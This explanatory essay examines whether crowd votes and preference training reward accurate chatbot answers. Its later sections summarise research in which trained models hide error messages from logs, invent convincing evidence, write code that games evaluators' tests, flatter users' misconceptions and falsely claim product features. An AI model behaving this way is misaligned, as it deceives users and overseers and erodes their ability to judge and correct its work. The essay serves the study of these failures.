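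A third study, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), found that people penalised answers with "mismatched" citations, where the numbers in the text don't correspond to the reference list. An answer might cite source 7, for example, when the list stops at 6. An extra unit of mismatch lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. A mismatch may be a sign that the model invented a reference, and it is sensible to dislike it. But readers can see a mismatch without opening any sources, so the finding doesn't show that anyone checked whether the sources supported the claims.

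It also rests on only 169 comparisons, judged by PhD-level annotators, and the true effect could plausibly be from 3 to 17 points. Four language models that judged the same pairs did not reliably penalize mismatches.

### Expertise, task or method?

Expertise probably helps voters check citations, since a researcher may know a cited paper and recognise that it is about something else. The hour of training may have helped as well. But the two sites differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from who was voting.

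Even among the same kind of voters, the weight for length varies with the task. On Search Arena, it was 0.334 over all questions but 0.156 on those that asked for a fact, which is close to the 0.141 that Zhao and colleagues found for researchers. People who want a fact may have little use for a long answer, whether or not they are experts. Only about 19% of Search Arena's questions asked for a fact, while many others asked for recommendations, analysis or creative writing.

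SciArena's design probably also reduced the influence of style on votes. It removed bold text and bullet points and gave both models the same passages, so voters had fewer superficial differences to react to and could pay more attention to how well each model used its sources.

Other evidence from science suggests that expert judges can also be swayed by appearances. In 169 comparisons judged by specialists, Hou and colleagues found that an extra unit of length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21 percentage points. All of the answers came from the same two models, so some of this effect may be due to quality rather than length. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes another science platform, on which literature reviews with more citations consistently got higher scores. Reviews that cited fewer papers but discussed them in more depth often did worse.

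The results also depend on the statistical method. Zhao and colleagues, who collected the SciArena votes, found small positive weights for length and for the number of citations. Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of those votes and found no reliable effect of length. They also found that an extra unit of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points.

The main reason is probably that Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each paper's share of an answer's citations. An answer that cites five papers once each scores about 2.3, while one that cites the same paper five times scores 0. Voters liked diversity. Among answers with equally diverse sources and equally distinctive content, additional citations are mostly repeats of papers already cited, so it makes sense that voters disliked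 them.

The way SciArena grouped citations is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. It combined irrelevant and contradicting citations, so its negative weight could come mostly from the contradicting ones. But on Search Arena, which counted them separately, irrelevant citations had a clearly positive weight and contradicting ones had no measurable effect, so combining them would probably not have produced a negative weight.

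To settle this, researchers and members of the public would need to vote on the same answers, with the same labels for every citation. The nearest thing so far is a small check by Miroyan and colleagues, in which three experts reviewed 100 Search Arena votes. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is lower than the agreement between researchers on SciArena, but part of the disagreement is to be expected because the experts had to guess what the person asking the question wanted.

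### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI, a company critical of Arena's voters, reviewed 500 of their votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It published two examples. In one, the two answers differed on when Dorothy says a particular line in *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer put it at her first sight of the Emerald City, and the losing answer correctly put it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has an area of 117.

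Surge AI later gave more examples. When someone asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years, voters preferred a confident plan with tables and sample portfolios to an answer explaining that this would take a ten-million-fold return and was impossible. They also preferred a beautifully formatted list of the best companies to work for, with invented rankings, to a plain and accurate one.

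These examples show that false answers sometimes win, but not how often, because Surge AI picked them to make its point.

The 52% figure is the share of votes with which Surge AI disagreed. People can disagree about which answer is better when both are accurate, or when neither contains any facts, so the figure isn't an error rate either. Surge AI didn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers could see how people had voted, or how it counted ties.

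The meaning of Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate depends heavily on how it counted ties. If every vote was for one answer or the other, Surge AI would have disagreed with about half of any random votes, so 52% would mean that the votes were no better than random. That is hard to reconcile with the 68% agreement that Miroyan and colleagues found on a related site. If ties and "both are bad" also counted, random votes would produce much more disagreement, and 52% would mean that the votes contained some useful information. Without knowing the method, we can't tell which interpretation is closer to the truth.

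Surge AI also has a financial interest in the argument, because it sells human evaluation of AI models. It runs a competing leaderboard, Antidote, on which specialists grade answers in their own fields. The company says they run the code, click the citations and sometimes spend hours on one response. In one case, they found that an answer about dopamine linked to real medical papers that had nothing to do with its claims. Many Search Arena voters seem to have missed this kind of error. But Surge AI hasn't shown how much more accurate its raters are, which would require outsiders to check their verdicts.

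Its claim that Arena's users decide after two seconds is also weak, because it offers no timing data. *RSI Arena* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly people vote on a small independent site. The site ran for four days, at a conference and online, and counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers. It also excluded all votes from browsers whose votes mostly failed this test. Of 1,685 ordinary votes, 1,291 (77%) passed. In a second round, 91% did. Visitors to an AI conference are probably more patient than the average Arena user, and reading an answer is not the same as checking it. But the figures don't fit the idea that nearly everyone votes at a glance.

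### Arena's reply and the Llama 4 episode

Arena accepts part of the criticism. When it launched the factuality ranking, it said that people find it hard to judge whether claims are correct and that votes may not always reflect correctness. It also argues that rewarding style isn't wrong, since a chatbot has to communicate well, but it worries that a stylish answer can hide plain errors. Earlier, as LMArena, it had defended preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and argued that everyone should be able to contribute to how AI develops. On that view, an outside reviewer who disagrees with a vote hasn't shown that the voter made a mistake.

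Arena has its own commercial interest in the value of its votes. It reported in 2026 that its revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year, eight months after it started selling its services.

Critics most often point to Llama 4 Maverick, a model that Meta released in April 2025. It went straight to second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users who had tried it and found it weaker than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released, one "optimized for conversationality", according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Surge AI published one of that version's replies to a user who had asked what time it was. The reply contained headings, emojis and compliments, but not the time. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described Arena's response to the affair as a "pseudo-apology".

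The episode shows that a company could tune a model to suit Arena's voters and get a high rank for a product that the public couldn't use. It is weaker evidence about whether voters prefer accurate answers, because nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of the two versions.

It also drew attention to private testing. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted as many as 27 Meta models being tested privately on Arena in a single month before the release. They argued that a company can test many versions and publish only the one that scores best, so luck inflates its result.

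Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It calculated that picking the best of 50 versions, with 3,000 votes, would add about 11 points to a score, and the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. On the chess scale, 11 extra points raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 52%. Arena also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

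## What can be inferred from votes alone?

When a wrong answer wins a vote, the voters may have missed the error, or they may have seen it and not minded. Collecting more votes can't show which happened, but pointing out the error to some of the voters can.

Someone who takes an orange when an apple is also on offer may prefer oranges or may not have noticed the apple. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) traces this problem in economics to a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak, who wanted to separate "perceptibility" from "desirability".

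### A model of missed errors

A simple model shows how a wrong answer can win. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A reader compares a right answer with a wrong one that is more polished. The model uses three numbers:

- s is the wrong answer's advantage in style.
- d is the detection rate, the chance that a reader notices the error.
- a is the weight that readers give to accuracy once they have noticed the error.

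Both s and a are in the same units as the Bradley–Terry scores, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of x. Readers who miss the error see only the difference in style, so they choose the right answer with probability σ(−s). Readers who notice it choose the right answer with probability σ(a − s). The share of all readers who choose the right answer is therefore:

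P = d·σ(a − s) + (1 − d)·σ(−s)

Suppose a = 2, s = 0.5 and d = 0.2. Out of 1,000 readers, 200 notice the error, and about 164 of them (82%) choose the right answer. The other 800 miss it, and about 302 of them (38%) choose the right answer because they happen to like it better. The right answer loses with 466 votes, or about 47%.

With these values of a and s, the right answer would win if more than about 28% of readers noticed the error. If the style advantage were 1 instead of 0.5, more than half would have to notice it. If the two answers were equally polished, the right one would win even if very few readers noticed the error, because everyone else would split evenly.

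Errors affect leaderboard results even less, because two models often both get a question right. Suppose a plain model is always right and a polished one is wrong on one question in ten. With the same numbers as before, the plain model gets about 39% of the votes. Even if readers caught every error, the plain model would get only 42%.

### Not noticing and not caring

Now suppose every reader notices the error but hardly cares about it, so d = 1 and a = 0.36. The share choosing the right answer is σ(0.36 − 0.5), which is again about 47%. Many combinations in between give the same result, such as half the readers noticing the error and giving accuracy a weight of about 0.72.

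This difference determines whether labeling the error would improve the votes. A label would raise the right answer's share from 47% to 82% if readers had missed the error, but would change nothing if they had seen it and hardly cared.

Comparing answers with larger and smaller differences in style doesn't solve the problem. If everyone notices the error but only one reader in five cares about it, with a weight of 2, the formula is the same as when everyone cares that much but only one in five notices, whatever the value of s.

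Knowing who cast each vote would help a little. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. With enough votes from each person, an analyst could find the fifth of readers who tend to vote against errors. But the votes wouldn't show whether the others missed the errors or ignored them.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves more generally that votes alone can't reveal the true quality of answers. In Xing's model, a vote depends on how much better one answer is, how much attention the reader pays to the difference, and a default pull towards one answer that has nothing to do with its quality. Whatever quality and attention you assume, some set of default pulls fits the votes perfectly, so a better reward model can't solve the problem.

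A near-even split in votes can mean that the two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way few readers can see. The Bradley–Terry model gives the answers similar scores in both cases.

### Why more votes don't help

Votes can mislead through random error or through bias. Random error comes from which readers happen to vote, and it shrinks as the number of votes grows. The right answer's share would typically be about 5 percentage points away from its long-run value of 47% with 100 votes, and about half a point away with 10,000. Bias pushes the result in the same direction however many people vote, so in this example extra votes only make us more certain of the wrong ranking.

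Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies when votes are independent and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under those conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. Goodin and Estlund (2004) point out in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that the same mathematics makes large groups almost certain to be wrong if each voter's chance is below one half. The table compares voters who are right 47% of the time, as in the example, with voters who are right 53% of the time.

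| Number of voters | Chance that the majority is right if each voter is right 53% of the time | If each voter is right 47% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 47% |
| 101 | 73% | 27% |
| 1,001 | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| 10,001 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

A big lead can make things worse too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a majority is right when it leads by m votes and each voter is right with probability p:

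1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^m)

If voters are right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority is right about 84% of the time. If they are right 47% of the time, a majority with the same two-vote lead is right about 44% of the time, and one with a 50-vote lead is right about once in 400 times.

Goodin and Estlund infer the voters' ability from the result. If a large group splits 60 to 40, and its members voted independently and with equal ability, each voter had either about a 60% or about a 40% chance of being right. The votes alone don't show which, so you need some other reason to trust the voters.

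A lopsided result can be easier to interpret. In a 70–30 split, voters are right either 70% or 30% of the time, and many people would find 30% hard to believe. A 53–47 split is harder to interpret because 53% and 47% are about equally plausible. If the winning answer is much more polished than the losing one, there is reason to doubt even a large majority.

Real votes aren't independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same misleading evidence. Everyone who compares the same two chatbot answers sees the same confident tone and neat headings. If polish misleads most readers on three questions in ten and most are right on the rest, the majority will be right on only about seven in ten, however many people vote.

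There is evidence that annotators' mistakes don't cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency in two sets of annotations was systematic and tended in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Because these were judgments of harm, the figure doesn't apply to factual errors.

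A ranking can even be wrong when every majority is right. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, where A is the best and C the worst. Suppose that 100 people compare each pair, but they pay close attention only to B and C, perhaps because those two openly contradict each other. The votes might look like this:

- A beats B by 60 to 40.
- A beats C by 60 to 40.
- B beats C by 88 to 12.

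The majority is right in all three pairs. But when every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by their total wins, so it puts B first with 128 votes, ahead of A with 120.

### How to tell the two apart

To find out whether readers miss an error or don't mind it, researchers can randomly divide them into three groups.

1. One group compares the two answers as usual. The share choosing the right answer is P.
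2. Another group sees the same answers with the error pointed out. This share is P1, and in the model it equals σ(a − s).
3. The last group sees the same answers after the researchers have corrected the error and changed nothing else. Both answers are now right, so the share choosing the plainer one shows the effect of style alone. This is P0, which equals σ(−s).

P is a mixture of P1 and P0, with d as the share of readers who noticed the error for themselves. Rearranging the formula gives:

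d = (P − P0) / (P1 − P0)

If most readers were missing the error, as in the original example, P1 would be 82% and P0 would be 38%. The formula then gives d = (46.6 − 37.8) / (81.8 − 37.8) = 0.2. If all readers had seen the error and hardly cared, pointing it out would change nothing, so P1 would be 47%, the same as P, and d would be 1. The experiment also gives a, which is the log-odds of P1 minus the log-odds of P0.

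The experiment needs many readers. With 1,000 in each group, the estimate of d would typically be off by about 5 percentage points in the original example. If readers hardly cared about the error, the estimate would typically be off by about 25 points, because P1 and P0 would be close together and small random differences would affect it more.

Experiments that disclosed falsehoods have measured something like P1, but they didn't collect all three shares for the same answers. The Bangalore study of medical advice came close. It found that 46% of people mostly chose the guideline treatment without an explanation, and 85% did with one. The study didn't measure P0, but the formula gives its highest estimate when P0 is zero. If the model's assumptions hold, at most about 54% of people (46/85) had already seen what was wrong with the other treatment.

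Economists have used a similar method to study shoppers. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found that people reacted to hard-to-see sales taxes as if they were only 25% of their real size. When the researchers tripled the tax rates, people's attention to them nearly doubled. Readers may also look harder for errors when more is at stake, so a detection rate measured on film trivia may underestimate how often they catch errors in answers about drug doses.

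### What could go wrong with the estimate

The most doubtful assumption is that pointing out an error doesn't change how much people care about errors. In Conlon's *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (2025), people chose between options, one of which was made up of coins and coloured boxes with fixed cash values. When Conlon told them the value of one item, their choices responded 69% more to that value. Most of them already knew it, but the message had drawn their attention to it.

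A note about a factual error could do the same. Suppose it raised the weight on accuracy by 69% in both versions of the example. The formula would then give 15% where only 20% of readers had noticed the error, and 59% where everyone had. Both estimates are too low, but they differ enough to show which problem is more serious. The size of the effect could be quite different for chatbot answers.

Conlon suggests running two such experiments side by side, each drawing attention to a different feature. For chatbot answers, researchers could point out a factual error to some readers and a difference in length to others, then compare how strongly each affected the votes. In Conlon's experiment, this approach estimated the relative value of the coins and boxes to within 11%. For chatbot answers, it would show how people weigh accuracy against length when they are thinking about both, but not how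 many errors they notice.

The formula also depends on some other assumptions:

- Readers believe the note about the error and remember it when they vote.
- The corrected answer is exactly as polished as the wrong one.
- People who notice errors by themselves care about accuracy as much as people who miss them.
- Readers don't think they have found errors in correct answers.

The model also doesn't distinguish readers who didn't check an answer from those who checked but couldn't tell it was wrong. A reminder to think about accuracy could help separate them. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reviews experiments in which people rated the accuracy of one news headline before deciding which others to share. They then shared relatively less false news, which suggests that some of them hadn't been thinking about accuracy. If a similar reminder changed votes on chatbot answers, we could draw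 the same conclusion about voters. If it changed nothing, voters might not care about accuracy, or they might be unable to recognise the errors.

Xing recommends recording how long people take to decide. In an earlier experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took about 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to it and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. Slow votes may therefore help identify close comparisons, but they are less likely to reveal errors that readers missed, since a reader who sees nothing wrong has no reason to slow down.

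### When people see only part of what happened

People judging a chatbot's answer can read all of it, but people judging a task that an AI system carried out on a computer may see only a summary of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine what RLHF teaches a system in that situation. The model assumes that a person sees part of what happened, guesses the rest and tends to choose whichever outcome seems better. Even with unlimited comparisons, training favours what looks best to that person, which may not be what is best.

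Lang and colleagues prove that when the two differ, the trained system must show at least one of two failures compared with an ideal system:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the person overestimates the system's results by more, and the system looks better overall. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.
- **Overjustification:** the person underestimates the system's results by less, but the results themselves are worse. The system has paid too high a price to make its work visible.

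In one example, a system has to install a graphics driver and then a second program. The person sees only a log, and the system can hide error messages from it. The driver is worth 1 point, a successful second installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts more points. Suppose it subtracts another 5 and the second installation works half the time.

If only the driver appears in the log, the system may have stopped there, which scores 1 point, or it may have hidden a failure, which scores −9. A person who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure will value this log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, which is still better than the −4 for a failure they can see.

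| What the system does | Real average value | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the second installation and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries it and hides errors | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Training favours hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation, even though showing them is better. The system would learn to show errors if the person judging its answers thought a hidden failure was more than 50% likely.

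Suspicion can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. In another of the examples, a successful installation produces no message. If the person takes silence to mean that nothing was installed, the system learns to produce a long log that the person doesn't want to read. A chatbot that fills its answers with unnecessary working to prove it was careful would be doing something similar.

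Knowing what people can't see helps, but it doesn't always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues changed the training method to account for the person's beliefs, and the new method found the best strategy in three of four small simulations. In the driver example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system was set to hide errors, so the person's choices can't show how much they value each outcome separately.

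The theorem makes strong assumptions about how people choose, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. It also doesn't cover cases where the system itself tells the person what happened. This matters for chatbots because they write the text that people judge. A chatbot that can state a false result has more ways to mislead than the system in the example.

### Why votes can't reveal honesty

Voters can't see what information a model had, so they can't tell whether its answer is honest. If one model has learned that an obscure composer was born in 1847 and another guesses the same year, voters see identical answers and can't favour the honest one.

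Fact-checking doesn't solve this. If 1847 is correct, a voter who looks it up will approve of both answers, even though one was a guess. The same voter will mark down an honest mistake, such as calling Pluto the ninth planet because the training text was outdated. In the model of missed errors, votes would measure only accuracy even if every reader noticed every error and cared about nothing else.

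An admission of ignorance is just as hard to judge, because a model that is withholding the answer can also write "I don't know".

To study honesty, researchers need evidence about what information the model has. They could ask it about the composer in many separate conversations. If the answers are 1847, then 1851, then 1839, the model is probably guessing, and stating any of those dates as fact is dishonest. If the answer is 1847 every time, the model may have real information, or it may be repeating the same guess. Researchers can also compare how confident an answer sounds with the probabilities the model assigns to different answers.

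Lang and colleagues link their work to "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding a reliable way to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. They describe the problem as unsolved. With such a method, people could ask the system in the installation example whether it had hidden an error and use the answer to judge its work.

### What votes do measure well

Votes are good evidence of what people like. Arena's votes can be used to predict which of two models its visitors will prefer next week on similar questions, and more votes make the prediction more precise. The biases that make votes a poor measure of accuracy don't undermine this prediction, because they will also affect which model visitors prefer next week.

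A single score for each model also summarises these preferences well. Xing tested this on 15,001 Arena votes comparing 32 models. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three results. The votes contained slightly more inconsistency of this kind than chance would explain. But the scores lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote, compared with the 1 bit in a fair coin toss.

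Votes are especially useful for questions of taste. The jury theorem applies only when there is a correct answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for some judgments of taste there may not be one. If someone asks for a birthday poem and prefers the funny one, no hidden fact makes this choice a mistake. But people can overlook things they care about. In Conlon's experiment, even people who knew what every coin and box was worth responded much more to some than to others.

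Votes can also be a good guide to accuracy when errors are easy to see. Most users will notice if a program crashes, if a reply is in the wrong language or if a list has seven items instead of the ten requested. In the example with a = 2 and s = 0.5, the right answer gets 82% of the votes if everyone notices the error. An overall leaderboard combines such votes with votes on questions where few users could spot a mistake.

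## What happens to a model's truthfulness when it is trained on preferences?

Training on preferences can make a model more or less truthful, depending largely on whether the people or software scoring the answers have what they need to recognise a wrong one. If they don't, training can teach a model to make false claims more often, or make its wrong answers harder to catch. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and rewards based on users' ratings had probably contributed. But OpenAI's InstructGPT models, also trained on preferences, were more truthful than GPT-3, and the best-known experiment on the harm from preference training has serious flaws.

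### How a small bias grows

In the invented example, most readers miss an error, and a polished wrong answer beats a plain right one by 53.4% to 46.6%. This is close to a tie on a leaderboard, but the same lead can have a much larger effect in training. The reward model learns from the votes to score the wrong answer about 0.14 higher on the Bradley–Terry scale, and training then makes that answer slightly more likely each time it comes up. Nobody looks up the fact at any stage, so training never penalizes the error.

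How far this goes depends on how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result for RLHF with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the training runs to its end point, the chance of each answer becomes:

new chance = old chance × exp(β × r) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the push, and Z is the number that makes the chances add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time before training.

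| β | Chance of the wrong answer if it won 53.4% of the votes | Chance of the wrong answer if the right one won 53.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22% | 18% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 49% | 6% |
| 20 | 79% | 2% |

Training therefore amplifies a slight preference for the truth just as it amplifies a slight preference for polish.

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If the wrong answer always scores even slightly above the right one, the user sees it whenever it is among the N. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, that happens 59% of the time with four answers and 97% of the time with 16.

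A model that almost always answered a question correctly before preference training is somewhat protected from learning to give the wrong answer. If it was wrong once in 1,000 times before training, a β of 20 would raise its error rate to about 1.5%.

In practice, training algorithms only approximate the formula, and a model can word an answer in many ways. When training optimizes strongly for the score, a few unusually high-scoring answers can determine what the model learns to say, even if answers of that kind score lower on average.

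Winning most of the comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher average reward either. Suppose answers that go along with a user's mistake win nine comparisons by 55 to 45, because hardly anyone notices the mistake, and lose a tenth by 95 to 5, because almost everyone does. The average of the ten log-odds in their favor is about −0.11, so corrections get the higher reward on average.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

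As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement with users' mistakes more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So these reward models scored truthful answers higher more often than not, but optimising for their scores would still make a model less truthful on a large minority of questions. A model that had been through full RLHF also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before it.

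### Do preference data reward agreement or truth?

They reward both, according to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from helpfulness data Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to what the user believed. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people preferred an answer.

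Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices, though it wasn't the best in every version of the analysis. People were also more likely to choose more truthful answers, other things being equal. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that weren't used to fit the regression, about the same share as a large reward model trained on the same data.

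GPT-4 labeled truthfulness using its own judgment of the answers, so the regression couldn't account for any errors that both GPT-4 and the crowdworkers missed. Also, an answer that matches what the user believes is often correct, because users are often right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined that last point in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Their data came from Anthropic, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries compared answers. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

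| Dataset | Overall gap | Gap when the user made a valid factual claim | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is appropriate. This fits two of the datasets better than the third, Arena, where the preference was strongest when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, such as who was to blame for a quarrel. The comparison also didn't control for length or quality, so some of the agreeable answers may have won for other reasons.

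Arena voters write their own prompts, which may affect how they vote. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who judge answers to their own questions will reward agreement more, because they share any misconception in the question, while a separate rater might not. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the same answers to both kinds of rater.

### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

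Sharma and colleagues also tested responses to users who state a misconception. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared a convincing answer that agreed with the user to two kinds of truthful answer. One only said that the user was wrong, and the other also explained why.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing answer, but for the misconceptions that were hardest to recognise as false, it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

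The 95% figure is less worrying than it sounds. The researchers chose each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts, taking the one that another reward model scored highest, and compared it with a short correction that gave no reasons. People in other experiments disliked bare refusals for much the same reason. The 45% figure is more worrying because both answers gave reasons in those cases.

Crowdworkers also compared the agreeing answers with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't search the internet, and they weren't the users who held the false belief. A rater who did hold it would probably have chosen the correction less often.

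Sharma and colleagues then looked at what optimisation did, and the effects were mixed:

- During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it. It also increasingly repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem.
- Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model, applied to an earlier Claude model, reduced the repetition of users' mistakes. It also made the model less likely to change a factual answer to suit the user.
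- Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had contributed.

In another test, the researchers prompted a model to agree with the misconceptions, then used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have left about 25%.

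The researchers also put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the reward model scored it. This made the reward model pick answers that were less sycophantic. The reward model therefore already had some of the information needed to score truthful answers higher, but its ordinary scores gave that information too little weight.

### Can training make errors harder to catch?

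The evidence so far concerns which answers get rewarded. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people get worse at judging a model's answers after training. They used two tasks:

- **Reading:** a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them.
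- **Programming:** a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on test cases of their own.

The 35 reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 programming evaluators were university students with Python experience. They earned more for correct judgments. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments and once with one built from Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs in roughly that way.

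| Task and reward | Rise in the share of answers people accepted | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

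The models' real accuracy barely changed. In the reading task with judgments of arguments, evaluators did worse than chance.

The evaluators were no less careful with the trained models. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes with both models, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. One of them passed only 27% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the evaluator's first test.

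### Why the experiment is disputed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that these results come largely from mistakes in the set-up. They found that the published code cut the stories to a few hundred tokens before passing them to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough of the story to answer the question.

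The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an answer only for how it sounded. Training a model on those rewards can teach it to persuade, but not which answer is right.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Arena-style preferences as the reward. They supplied the whole story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

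When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing. However, reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which had been the clearest sign of trouble in the original experiment. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the change of model or the added reasoning may also have removed some of the harm.

The criticism is convincing, but it covers only one of the three training set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive in the 28% of cases where it is wrong. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has rerun that training with complete descriptions.

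Wen and colleagues' results still illustrate what happens when the reward can't detect errors, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a developer would normally make sure the model could read the text it was answering questions about.

### A shopping assistant with an incentive to say yes

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the rater can't see the facts. A chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, and the customer wants a particular feature, such as 5G support. The customer can see the prices but must rely on the chatbot for everything else.

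The researchers told the chatbot that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product didn't, or didn't tell it either way. They then compared what Llama 3 8B, a small model, told customers before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the chatbot's information said | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
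| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It doesn't have the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers knew what information the model had, so their results are evidence about honesty, which votes alone can't provide. When that information didn't settle the question, a positive claim was dishonest even if it happened to be true.

Training might have made the model confused about the products instead. To check, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the features and used the probabilities it assigned to the options as its "beliefs". They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index:

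index = 1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|

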